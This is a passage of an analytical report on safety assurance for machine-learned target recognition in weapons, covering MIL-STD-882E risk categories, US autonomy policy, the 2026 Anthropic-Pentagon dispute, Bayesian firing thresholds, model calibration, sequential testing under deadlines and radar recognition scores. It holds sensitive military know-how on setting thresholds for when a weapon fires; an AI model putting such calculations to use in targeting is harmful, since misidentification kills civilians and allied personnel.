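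Category 3 requires several redundant, independent safeguards for each hazardous condition. Without them, an advisory system is closest to the second part of category 2, which covers a display on which the operator must act immediately and where a software fault "will allow, or fail to prevent" the mishap. This wording fits an alarm better than an identification display, because a failed alarm causes harm when the operator does nothing, while a wrong "hostile" label causes harm by leading the operator to fire. In both cases, however, the operator depends on the display, and an explanatory note includes the assumption that the operator has no more time than an adequate response requires.

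The reasoning can be written as a product:

P(mistaken launch) = P(wrong "hostile" label) × P(operator accepts it, given that it is wrong).

The second factor is 1 when a model fires by itself, because no operator can reject a wrong label. When the model only advises an operator, the factor depends on what else the operator knows. Suppose an operator with good independent evidence accepts 10 per cent of wrong labels, while one with ten seconds and no other evidence accepts 95 per cent. These figures are invented, and real ones have to come from experiments on how well operators catch errors. If they were right, advice to the second operator would carry almost the same risk as direct control, and the two operators' systems would belong in different categories.

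The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was in nearly the same position as the second operator. A person decided to fire, but based that decision almost entirely on the system's false labelling of the aircraft as a missile.

The Gettysburg incident shows how a category can change after engineers have assigned it. An engineer could have counted the ship's IFF, data link and radar coverage as redundant sources and put an advisory model in category 3, but on the night the crew could not fully rely on any of them. The standard requires the programme office to keep tracking hazards for as long as the system is in service, but this only works if crews' fault reports reach the office.

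### What the strictest level demands of a learned model

Nagy and Sivapragasam conclude that the full set of tasks would probably be impossible to carry out on a learned function whose failure could lead to a Catastrophic mishap. They single out code analysis as the obstacle. For ordinary software, engineers can use modified condition/decision coverage, in which tests show that each condition in a rule can change the outcome by itself. For the rule "descending, fast and no IFF reply means hostile", they vary one condition at a time and watch the result.

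In a neural network, the code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, in the same way whether the network recognises aircraft or cats. A handful of inputs may run every line. The network's behaviour comes from the learned numbers, often millions of them, which no engineer wrote and nobody can review one by one. A team could finish the code analysis without learning anything about when the network will mistake an airliner for a fighter. Nagy and Sivapragasam add that testing every input is theoretically possible for some designs but takes far too long even for small ones.

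The paper recommends reducing the model's authority instead. If engineers add independent components that can catch its errors, the function moves to category 3, the index falls to 2 and the code analysis is no longer compulsory. This is good engineering if the components are independent. A second model trained on the same recordings, or using the same faulty IFF feed, would tend to make the same mistakes. Index 2 also still requires an analysis of the design, and the paper lists as an open question what such an analysis means when even the developer has a limited understanding of how the network works. It is also tempting to reclassify a system on paper because nobody can do the work that its true category requires.

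The paper's test case is fictional but resembles target recognition. Two robots carry hazardous packages to one person, whom an image recogniser must pick out from bystanders with a similar profile. Delivery to the wrong person counts as Catastrophic. The paper's list of stakeholders in such a system includes a user who assumes it is safe, unaware of how little rigour went into it, and a programme manager who accepts the risk under pressure to meet a military requirement.

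A programme manager can leave index 1 tasks undone without breaking the rules, but the Department of Defense requires the programme to record the contribution to system risk as high. The manager then decides whether to pay for the tasks or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk, which a representative of the users must agree to. The strictest class therefore allows a programme to proceed without completing the tasks if the risk is formally accepted. Where the tasks are impossible, this acceptance could become routine.

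Crew training is also a weak substitute. The standard ranks ways to reduce risk from most to least preferred: remove the hazard, change the design, add engineered safety features, add warnings, and rely on procedures and training. For Catastrophic and Critical hazards, programmes should avoid relying on procedures and training alone.

Even these obligations depend on the contract. If a contract cites the standard without naming particular tasks, only the definitions and general requirements are mandatory. JS-SSA's *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide from the armed services' software safety authorities, warns that a programme is likely to fail to meet the services' requirements if its statement of work leaves out the safety tasks.

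### The slow revision of the standard

Edition E dates from 2012 and contains no guidance on machine learning. Green (2023), in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, reported that the Air Force drafted an edition F in January 2021. The draft's cover letter called the existing guidance on machine learning and AI "woefully lacking", because software hazard analysis had long assumed deterministic software. The draft was to include a separate AI criticality index, which was still under development.

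That draft did not become the new standard. According to Hales, a joint working group first considered whether an outside standard could replace edition E. It identified 31 candidates, thought only one was viable, and then rejected that one too. Change 1 followed in September 2023, but Hales lists only changes concerning civilian harm and routine updates, and none concerning AI. A year later, DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a technical group had found 62 gaps in edition E. They also reported that the Air Force would prepare edition F only if the working group recommended it and a standards council approved.

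Edition F does not appear to have come out since. In June 2026, a catalogue entry for GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) still listed Change 1 as the latest version. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a local safety supplement dated 1 May, cites edition E.

Engineers have filled part of the gap with separate guidance. Green describes Navy guidelines with 14 tasks for learned functions, covering requirements, architecture, algorithm design, code and testing. A Pentagon training course that DeLuca and Vega outlined in 2024 also draws on special guidance about the level of rigour for machine learning. DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024) presents Army aviation's own scheme, which grades AI from decision aids up to systems whose decisions nobody can override. These efforts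 are useful, but a contractor who works for two services may have to meet two different standards for sufficient evidence.

### What approval requires

The safety standard is one of several requirements for engagement functions. The main American policy on weapons that select targets is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This includes a system that fires unless someone stops it. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that does not require a person to approve each shot.

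The Department requires rigorous checking of hardware and software, realistic testing, system safety work in line with MIL-STD-882E, and controls that trained operators can readily understand. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), in AGORA's plain-text copy, requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, or else to end the engagement or obtain more input from the operator. After changing the software, engineers must retest it to check that the change has not degraded its safety features. Retesting would be difficult for a model like the one on the F-35, which engineers retrained within minutes between flights, unless most of the work were automatic.

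Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt from this review. So are weapons that defend a crewed ship or an occupied base against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target objects, not people. A learned model that fired a ship's air-defence missiles under supervision could therefore escape senior review, even though its index under MIL-STD-882E would be 1. An advisory model would usually escape it too. It makes sense not to slow established defences, but a weapon meant to target only objects could still kill people if its model mistook an airliner for a missile. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need.

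An official called the 2023 directive "a clarification, not a major change" from its 2012 predecessor, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense much the same, and thought the new flowchart and working group would help developers through the process without major new limits on what they could build.

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a legal review of any new weapon a state develops or acquires, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. To review a weapon that uses a learned recogniser, lawyers have to know how the weapon behaves in its expected use, so they depend on the same test results as the safety engineers. Substantial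 retraining could make an earlier review out of date.

Approval of the weapon does not settle whether a particular attack is lawful. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives. Under Article 57 of the protocol, they must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not. The United Kingdom understands "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time. When a ship has nine seconds, very little is possible, so most of the precautions have to come earlier. The staff must plot the air routes, limit the sector in which automatic fire is allowed and check that the IFF works. American commanders and operators must also use autonomous weapons with appropriate care and follow weapon safety rules and the law of war (Garamone, 2023, *DOD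 Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*).

Britain's Ministry of Defence published rules specifically for AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. They turn five ethical principles, including human responsibility, understanding and reliability, into duties for project teams throughout a system's life. Each part of the defence organisation needs a senior officer responsible for AI, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. The ministry's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can meet this requirement by supervising the system live or by setting its limits in advance. British policy therefore allows the preset doctrine that Ousborne recommended for ships, provided that people set it with care.

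The American armed forces are preparing to delegate more to AI. Their joint targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, describes how they expect to use AI that initiates action while people monitor it, but it does not certify any system. Under MIL-STD-882E, such a system belongs in category 2 if the people monitoring it have the time and the independent evidence to intervene, and in category 1 if they do not.

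Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026 to speed up the adoption of drones and robotic systems. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo of 30 November gave the command until 1 October 2027 to reach initial operational capability. According to the memo, the secretary can delegate his existing authorities if Congress does not legislate in time. Vincent mentions no change to the rules for approving weapons, so the command seems to bring tighter deadlines under the existing requirements.

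### Whether strict assurance costs lives

The main objection to strict assurance is that it takes time, and people die in the meantime. An Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait. If a learned recogniser would help a base stop drones that now get through, each month of analysis leaves soldiers exposed to attacks the recogniser might have prevented. The record of systems already in service strengthens the objection, because crews and hand-written rules made the errors of 1988, 2003 and 2024. If a learned model would make fewer errors, delaying it means more deaths from fratricide as well as from missed attackers. A safety process that requires more evidence for a learned model than for the equipment it replaces may therefore keep the worse system in service.

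A simple comparison helps to show what the argument depends on. Suppose that a new defence would save *s* lives a month, that assurance would delay it by *d* months, and that the extra work would prevent *r* wrongful deaths a month over a service life of *T* months. Waiting then saves more lives than it costs if

r × T > s × d.

If a defensive system would save two lives a month, delaying it by a year would lead to 24 deaths. To justify that delay over ten years of service, the assurance work would have to prevent more than 24 wrongful deaths, or about one every five months. Preventing a single airliner shootdown would be more than enough. But if the system would stop a missile from hitting a carrier with thousands of people aboard, even a short delay could lead to more deaths than the assurance work prevents.

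The formula omits many factors, including attacks that a stronger defence would deter. Its main weakness as an argument for speed is that *r* depends on how often the model is wrong and how many of those errors the extra work would remove, and nobody knows either figure without testing. A commander who fields an untested model may be making the right choice but cannot know it, and the people at risk from a false hostile include allied pilots and airline passengers who had no part in the decision. The claim that the model beats the existing crews also needs testing, because it compares two error rates.

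Patriot's use in Iraq shows that fielding a system quickly does not always conflict with assuring its safety. Withholding Patriot until it was perfect would have been hard to defend, given its record against missiles. But warning the crews about the misclassifications seen in testing would not have delayed deployment, and safe return corridors for aircraft would not have required a new missile or radar. Critics of slow procurement have no reason to oppose such measures, which are cheap and among the most valuable assurance work.

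Limited, staged use is the most sensible answer when the threat is urgent. A model can first run silently alongside the existing system while engineers compare its labels with what the objects turned out to be. It can then advise crews who have other evidence. Later, it might fire under supervision, perhaps only at very low and very fast objects over open sea, away from air routes, where there is almost nothing civilian it could hit. MIL-STD-882E already allows for this through a category called event risk, which applies to one configuration of a system during a particular test, demonstration or fielding. A system may need several separate risk acceptances over its life.

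Staging has its own weaknesses. Results from the open sea are weak evidence of performance in a crowded strait, and calm months may produce very few hostile tracks to learn from. Justifying each step statistically can take a very large number of error-free trials. Success also creates pressure to widen the limits before anyone has gathered evidence to support doing so.

A staged approach therefore needs conditions for stopping as well as advancing, and a reliable way to report errors. The law firm Wiley describes one proposal for reporting in *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*. The draft programme would let Pentagon staff and contractors report events in which an AI system caused or could foreseeably have caused unintended harm, or operated outside its approved limits. Near misses would count, which is important because they should be much more common than shootdowns.

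### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, reliability became part of a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic wanted its contract to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, and he supported partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine. But he argued that current frontier models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that without proper oversight such weapons could not be trusted to show the judgement of trained troops. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted the offer.

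Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, replied that the department did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but that no company would dictate how the department made operational decisions. He said Anthropic's restrictions could endanger military operations and troops. When Anthropic did not change its position, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

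Much of the quarrel was about who should decide, and on that the Pentagon had a reasonable point. Under MIL-STD-882E, a government authority accepts the risk of a weapon, not the supplier. A supplier's policy is also a fragile safeguard, since a competitor may sell without it. But "all lawful purposes" does not answer Amodei's objection, because a use can be lawful and still carry a high risk that nobody has analysed. When a developer warns that its product is unfit for a task, a safety engineer ought to record that warning as evidence.

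Neither side's statements gave an error rate for identifying targets. Amodei was writing about large general-purpose models. A small recogniser trained only on radar returns might be more or less reliable than Claude at that one task, but the dispute produced no evidence either way.

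## Probability, cost and the decision to fire

An error rate alone would not have settled that dispute. The same rate can be acceptable or disastrous, depending on how many harmless objects a system encounters for each enemy and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Probability theory can combine these quantities into a rule for when to fire.

### False alarms when enemies are rare

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a probability. It is simplest to use with odds, meaning the probability that an object is hostile divided by the probability that it is not:

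odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio measures how many times more likely a hostile object is to produce the evidence than a friendly one. If 60 per cent of enemy aircraft and 2 per cent of friendly aircraft produce a certain radar echo, the ratio is 30. The prior odds, which don't take this evidence into account, come from the base rate, the share of hostile objects among everything the system detects.

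In Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Suppose a recogniser had flagged every missile as hostile and wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of the friendly flights. It would have raised nine correct alarms and about 41 false ones, so only 18 per cent of its alarms would have been right. The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. It is 1 ÷ 0.001, or 1,000, so the odds that a flagged object was hostile would be 1,000 × 9 ÷ 41,000, or 0.22, which is a probability of 18 per cent.

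The Defense Science Board rounded the ratio to 4,000 friends for each enemy. At that ratio, a crew that wants to be 99 per cent certain that a target is an enemy (odds of 99 to 1) needs evidence that is 396,000 times (99 × 4,000) more likely to come from an enemy than from a friend.

Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, an error rate about 20 times lower than this hypothetical recogniser's.

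The example simplifies in ways that partly offset each other. It counts one look per flight, but the batteries had millions of chances to observe friendly aircraft, and over two million looks even an error rate of one in a million would produce two mistakes. But many flights never came near a battery, and most aircraft look so unlike a ballistic missile that a very large likelihood ratio may be achievable for them. The main danger is to the few flights that resemble a missile, such as a jet descending steeply towards its base. For those, the useful base rate is the share of missiles among similar tracks at that place and time. That share is much higher during a missile raid than on a quiet night.

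### The probability needed to fire

Knowing the probability that an object is hostile does not tell a crew whether to fire. Call that probability p. Let Cw be the cost of hitting a wrong target, and Cm the cost of sparing a real threat, each measured against what would have happened if the crew had acted correctly. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × Cw, and holding fire has an expected cost of p × Cm. Firing is the cheaper choice if

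(1 − p) × Cw < p × Cm,

which rearranges to

p > Cw ÷ (Cw + Cm).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. The table shows how much it can change when one mistake is worse than the other. The values for harm are invented and count only expected deaths.

| Situation | Cw | Cm | Fire only if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship under missile attack, where the object might be a friendly jet with two crew | 2 | 40 | 5% |
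| The same ship, where the object might be an airliner with 290 people aboard | 290 | 40 | 88% |
| Strike on a suspected missile launcher parked beside houses | 10 | 1 | 91% |

The figure of 40 assumes a missile that would kill 200 sailors if it hit and has a 20 per cent chance of getting past the ship's other defences. The launcher has a low Cm because the attackers may find it again, or other units may intercept what it fires.

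Being under attack therefore does not always justify a low threshold. If the crew cannot tell which kind of harmless object it might be looking at, Cw is an average weighted by how likely each kind is. Even a small chance of an airliner then affects the threshold a great deal. If a harmless object would be a friendly jet nine times in ten and an airliner one time in ten, Cw is about 31 and the threshold is 44 per cent.

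In the launcher case, a strike may kill bystanders even if the identification is correct. Those deaths reduce Cm because they offset some of the harm that a correct strike prevents. If they outweigh that harm, Cm is negative and no degree of certainty about the target can justify the strike.

Combining the threshold with Bayes' rule shows how strong the evidence has to be:

likelihood ratio > (friends per enemy) × (Cw ÷ Cm).

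Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, derived a rule of this form for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that works for the Pentagon. He illustrated it with invented performance figures for four sources of identification: IFF, visual observation, non-cooperative recognition and a data network. In these figures, the absence of an IFF reply is 2.25 times as likely from a hostile aircraft as from a friendly one. Multiplying the likelihood ratios for the most hostile reading from each source gives 270, the strongest evidence of hostility the four can produce together.

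Ralston's invented costs make wrongly labelling a friend "hostile" nine times as costly as failing to label an enemy "hostile", when the alternative is the next label down, "unknown, assume enemy". If 90 per cent of aircraft are friendly, there are nine friends per enemy, so the sensor readings must be at least 9 × 9, or 81, times as likely to come from an enemy as from a friend. A few combinations of readings meet this threshold. If 99 per cent are friendly, the threshold is 99 × 9, or 891, which no combination of readings from these sensors can reach. Never labelling an aircraft hostile then has the lowest expected cost. Ralston suggests that such a mix could arise after several days of a successful air campaign, which is close to the situation of the Patriot crews.

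Even in the easier case, where 90 per cent of aircraft are friendly, the rule's caution means that it labels only 13 per cent of enemies "hostile", along with 0.06 per cent of friends. It labels another 65 per cent of enemies "unknown, assume enemy", which would not normally lead straight to an engagement. Better sensors would reduce the number of missed enemies. When Ralston added three more mediocre but independent sources and set the system to catch half of the enemies, the share of friends wrongly labelled "hostile" fell from about 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

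The likelihood ratio depends only on the sensors, which engineers can measure. The threshold depends only on the mix of friends and enemies, which intelligence staff can estimate, and on the costs, which commanders can judge. Moving the system to another theatre may therefore require a new threshold but no retraining, if the sensors and aircraft behave as before. A model trained to output "fire" or "do not fire" would combine the sensors, the mix and the costs, making them hard to check separately.

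### Who sets the costs

Ralston treats the costs as subjective judgements for command authorities to make. He lists what commanders would have to consider, including an attacker's payload, the vulnerability of its possible targets, the strength of other defences and the political consequences of fratricide. He doubts that analysis can ever remove the need for judgement.

Some air-defence systems already require such numbers. *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* describes the standard fusion process, in which a table holds a loss value for each combination of assigned identity and true object type. The software multiplies these values by the probabilities and recommends the identity with the lowest expected loss. Engineers have to supply separate tables for changed circumstances, such as a move from peace to tension or an object entering the ship's self-defence zone.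 Somebody therefore has to weigh the harm of misidentifying an airliner against the harm of missing an attacker long before a crew sees the track.

The strongest objection to deciding by expected cost is moral and legal. Such a rule lets a large enough benefit outweigh any harm to civilians, but the law of war forbids deliberate attacks on civilians whatever the benefit. The 5 per cent threshold in the table is hard to defend against this objection, because a crew following it could fire at something it believes is 95 per cent likely not to be an enemy.

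In 2023 the Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual. Under the new wording, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a series of posts by legal scholars, commanders must presume that a person or object is protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates a military objective. An earlier version of the manual had argued against such a presumption. According to another post in the series, it warned that fighters might exploit the rule by hiding among civilians, which could put more civilians at risk. The same concern applies to any published firing threshold, since an enemy who knows the threshold can try to stay below it.

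The presumption does not set a numerical threshold. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, recalls in his contribution to the series that he and two colleagues pressed for a change in 2016 while conceding that it might be difficult to say "how much doubt is too much doubt". *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) argues that treating the required certainty as a single threshold does not reflect how armed forces select targets. The formula is consistent with this in one respect, because its threshold changes with the stakes. A sensible compromise is to use the formula but add a legal minimum level of certainty, below which no estimate of military benefit can justify firing.

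Any rule for firing weighs failing to fire on a hostile object against firing on one that is not hostile, even if nobody puts numbers on the two mistakes. A crew that fires whenever it thinks an object is at least 20 per cent likely to be hostile is behaving as if the first mistake were four times as bad as the second. If software chooses the likelier of two labels, "hostile" or "friendly", and the ship fires on every "hostile", the threshold is 50 per cent, which treats the two mistakes as equally bad, though perhaps nobody intended that. If the weighting is written down, commanders and lawyers can at least examine and challenge it.

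The numbers also don't need to be precise to be useful. If wrongly striking the launcher is 3 to 30 times as bad as wrongly sparing it, the threshold for firing lies between 75 and 97 per cent certainty. Anyone who accepts that range should hold fire at 50 per cent and can agree that the identification is good enough at 99 per cent. Their disagreement matters only between 75 and 97 per cent, and the software can send those cases to a person if time allows.

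Another approach avoids assigning costs to errors. It caps the rate of each type of error, for example at 1 per cent, and assigns no identity if the evidence is too weak. Ralston found that with mediocre sensors this leaves a large share of objects unidentified. It also postpones the problem of cost, because a crew still has to decide whether to fire at an unidentified incoming object.

### Calibration

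The threshold applies to a probability, but a learned model produces a score. Many classifiers give scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 across the possible classes, so they look like probabilities. A model is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. For example, of the objects to which a calibrated model gives a score of 0.8 for hostile, about 80 per cent are hostile.

A model can rank targets correctly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose it gives every real missile a score of 0.99 and every friendly aircraft 0.97. A cut-off of 0.98 would separate them without error, but a crew that read the scores as probabilities of a missile would fire at the friendly aircraft too. Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026), in *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*, treat ranking and calibration as separate goals with separate measures.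 They tested recognisers on image, audio and text benchmarks, none of which involved military targets, so their results cannot show how well calibrated a target recogniser would be.

They also explain why some measures of confidence mislead, such as how far the evidence has moved the model from its starting probabilities. A model might begin with 20 equally likely aircraft types and end with an even split between a fighter and an airliner. The evidence was informative because it ruled out 18 types, but whichever of the two the model names has a 50 per cent chance of being wrong. The better measure for a decision is the probability that the chosen answer is wrong. Under Chow's rule, a classical result in decision theory, a system should decline to answer if the expected cost of its best answer exceeds the cost of declining.

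Engineers can often correct poor calibration by comparing a model's scores with actual outcomes on data not used in training, then fitting a curve that converts scores into probabilities. The correction holds only for similar data and can fail on unfamiliar objects.

Even a perfectly calibrated score can be the wrong probability for the mission, because it reflects the mix of friends and enemies in the data used to train and calibrate the model. Developers often include far more enemy examples than a crew would meet, since a model learns little about missiles from a data set with one missile in 4,000. The correction is

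corrected odds = model's odds × (hostile-to-friendly ratio in use ÷ hostile-to-friendly ratio in training).

Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of friends and enemies gives an object a 99 per cent chance of being hostile, or odds of 99 to 1. If the crew meets 4,000 friends for each enemy, the corrected odds are 99 ÷ 4,000, or about 0.025, and the probability is 2.4 per cent. The same correction turns a score of 0.9999 into 71 per cent. For a model with more than two classes, engineers multiply each class's score by its share of the objects met in use, divide by its share of the training data, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. One class should cover objects outside the training set, which is why Erlygin and colleagues include a starting probability for the unknown.

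The correction follows from the same separation that Ralston used, since changing the mix does not change the likelihood ratios. It works only if the original score was calibrated, each type of object looks the same in use as in training, and staff have a good estimate of the mix. If they overestimate the share of enemies tenfold, the corrected odds will be about ten times too high.

If the Gettysburg's crew had told a fusion system that all friendly aircraft had landed, as observers aboard believed, the system would have pushed every remaining track towards "hostile". The standard fusion process offers some protection because it compares the evidence with the expected mix of aircraft and alerts the operator if the sensors indicate something that was supposed to be unlikely. This alert would have helped only if a working sensor had still been producing evidence of a friendly aircraft.

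### Waiting for another look

A crew can often postpone the decision and collect more evidence, but the missile gets closer with each look. *CC-AOS* (Yu, 2026), a draft paper on when to stop collecting observations, sets out the standard solution, which is to stop when the expected cost of deciding now is no greater than the cost of another look plus the expected cost of deciding later. Working backwards from the deadline, when waiting is no longer possible, gives the best choice at each earlier moment.

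Suppose firing on a friendly object and failing to fire on a hostile one each cost 10 units, and an object has a 30 per cent chance of being hostile. If the crew decides now, it should hold fire, at an expected cost of 3 units. Another look that is right 90 per cent of the time, whether the object is hostile or friendly, would reduce the expected cost to 1 unit, so it is worth taking if the delay costs less than 2 units. The best action on the same evidence can change when less time is left, because the crew has fewer chances to correct its view.

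Yu trained a neural network to estimate the value of waiting for many combinations of cost and deadline. On a benchmark of engine noise, the network did better than a rival method fitted separately to each combination, but on average it only matched simple fixed thresholds tuned on data. A fixed threshold is much easier to inspect than a neural network, so a weapons programme would need evidence of a real gain before replacing it.

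The sequential probability ratio test, the classic rule for this kind of problem, came out of weapons testing. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* recounts that during the Second World War the US Navy was comparing two projectile designs with a test that fixed the number of firings in advance. Captain Garret Schuyler objected that an experienced officer could often see the answer long before the end. Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis, then working for a government statistics group, could not fully solve the problem and took it to Abraham Wald, who published his solution in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945).

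Applied to identification, the test multiplies together the likelihood ratios from successive looks. It declares the object hostile if the product rises to an upper limit A, declares it friendly if the product falls to a lower limit B, and otherwise calls for another look. The limits come from the errors that the designer will tolerate:

A = (1 − β) ÷ α and B = β ÷ (1 − α),

where α is the probability of calling a friendly object hostile and β is the probability of calling a hostile one friendly.

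Suppose the designer tolerates an α of 0.0001 and a β of 0.01. Then A is 0.99 ÷ 0.0001, or 9,900, and B is about 0.01. Adding logarithms is easier than multiplying ratios, and the natural logarithms of these limits are about 9.2 and −4.6. If each look at a hostile object takes two seconds and adds 1.5 to the total on average, the object typically reaches the upper limit after seven looks, or 14 seconds. A friendly object whose evidence accumulates just as quickly in the other direction would typically be cleared in four looks, because the lower limit is closer to zero.

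When looks are independent and alike, no test with the same error rates needs fewer looks on average. The saving over a test with a fixed number of looks can be large. Such a test would need 13 looks, or 26 seconds, to achieve the same two error rates if the evidence from each look follows a normal distribution. The limits are also conservative, because the last look usually carries the evidence past them. In one of QuantEcon's simulations, with targets of 5 and 10 per cent, the actual error rates were 1.2 and 2.2 per cent. Decisions took longer when the two possibilities were more similar.

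A learned model can supply the likelihood ratios. *Sequential Density Ratio Estimation for Simultaneous Optimization of Speed and Accuracy* (2020) describes networks that learn the ratio directly, which is easier than estimating how likely the evidence is under each possibility and then dividing. The test still depends on each observation adding new information. For example, seven interrogations of the same broken transponder add very little after the first.

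An α of 0.0001 means that the test wrongly flags one in 10,000 friendly objects, not that one in 10,000 alarms is false. Out of 41,000 friendly flights, it could flag about four, alongside nine real missiles.

### What a deadline costs

Now suppose the crew must decide within eight seconds. That allows only four looks, so the evidence from a typical missile reaches 6 instead of 9.2, a likelihood ratio of about 400 instead of 9,900. The designer can no longer have both of the original error rates. With the same normal distribution as before, the best possible rules after four looks give these results:

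| Designer's priority | Friendly objects called hostile | Hostile objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the limit on false hostiles | 0.01% | 60% |
| Make the two error rates equal | 4% | 4% |
| Keep the limit on missed hostiles | 13% | 1% |

None of these would be satisfactory on a ship near an air route. A better classifier would help by extracting more evidence from each look, and a faster sensor would help by fitting more looks into the eight seconds. Otherwise, the designer has to choose which mistake to make more often, and that choice depends on Cw and Cm.

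Using Wald's original limits and stopping at the deadline would be a poor solution. If the ship treated every undecided object as friendly, it would identify fewer than one in five real missiles after four looks. The best four-look test would identify 40 per cent without exceeding the same limit on false hostiles. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (Clerico, Wegel and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with a hard deadline, the best test between two fully specified possibilities is the classical one for a fixed number of observations, and that methods that are best in the long run can be strictly worse. Error rates measured without a time limit therefore do not apply to a recogniser that is fielded with one.

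Knowledge gathered before the encounter can change the odds more than the missing looks would have. If there are 4,000 friends for each enemy, a likelihood ratio of 400 gives a probability of only 9 per cent that the contact is an enemy. If there are nine friends for each enemy, the same evidence gives 98 per cent, which is above every threshold in the earlier table. The three extra looks would typically have multiplied the odds by about 90, but changing from the first mix to the second multiplies them by more than 400. A crew that knows when friendly aircraft are due back and where the airliners fly can tell which mix applies. This is one reason the Gettysburg's absence from the planning of that night's strikes was so harmful.

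Many deadlines are also less abrupt than this. Clerico and colleagues allow the value of a decision to decline over time, and a ship's defence is similar. In the earlier example of a supersonic missile, the crew had nine seconds if it wanted to keep the chance of a second shot, and 21 seconds if it would accept only one. Ignoring all other delays, there is time for four looks in the nine seconds and seven in the 21.

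If each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of success and the two shots are independent, two shots would stop 91 per cent of missiles and one would stop 70 per cent. Waiting for the full seven looks would therefore raise a real missile's chance of getting through from 9 to 30 per cent. That could be worth accepting if the object might be an airliner. Over empty sea, far from any air route, the crew would probably do better to fire early.

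## Where learned target recognition fails

The measured accuracy of a learned recogniser often doesn't hold in combat, although the calculations for deciding when to fire assume it will. Its accuracy depends on how closely the battlefield resembles its training data, and an enemy has good reason to make the two differ.

### How a recogniser learns and what its score means

Radar imaging is a useful example because it works at night and through cloud. A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) on a moving aircraft or satellite combines the echoes it collects along its path, as if it had one very long antenna. The image looks like a grainy black-and-white photograph, but its brightness depends on how strongly each surface reflects radar waves back to the sensor. A metal plate can look bright from one angle and be nearly invisible from another.

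*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the classic design to Lincoln Laboratory, an American research centre, in 1993. The software first discards the parts of the scene that obviously contain no target. It then examines the remaining patches more closely to separate real objects from natural clutter, and assigns each object a type.

The early steps matter because a vehicle occupies a tiny part of the scene. An image of a 10 km by 10 km area at 0.3 m per pixel has about 1.1 billion pixels. A detector that wrongly flagged one background pixel in a million would flag about 1,100 of them, and the later steps would have to remove them.

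To train the classifier, engineers show it images with known labels and adjust its internal numbers to reduce a penalty. The usual penalty for one image is

−ln(score given to the correct type).

A score of 0.9 for the correct type gives a training penalty of about 0.1, and a score of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6. Training therefore pushes the model towards high scores for the types in its data. The penalty does not discourage a high score for an object that never appears in that data.

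The scores come from a conversion called softmax. The network produces a raw number z for each type, and softmax turns these into scores that add up to 1:

score for type i = e^(zᵢ) ÷ (sum of e^z over all types).

Suppose a model knows only tanks, trucks and missile launchers, and an image produces raw numbers of 8, 2 and 1 respectively. Softmax gives "tank" a score of 99.7 per cent. An image of another object produces 1, −5 and −6. The raw evidence for a tank is much weaker, but the gaps between the numbers are the same, so "tank" again gets 99.7 per cent. The score measures how much better "tank" fits than the other types on the list, so it can be high even when the object fits all of them badly.

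### Scarce examples and simulated ones

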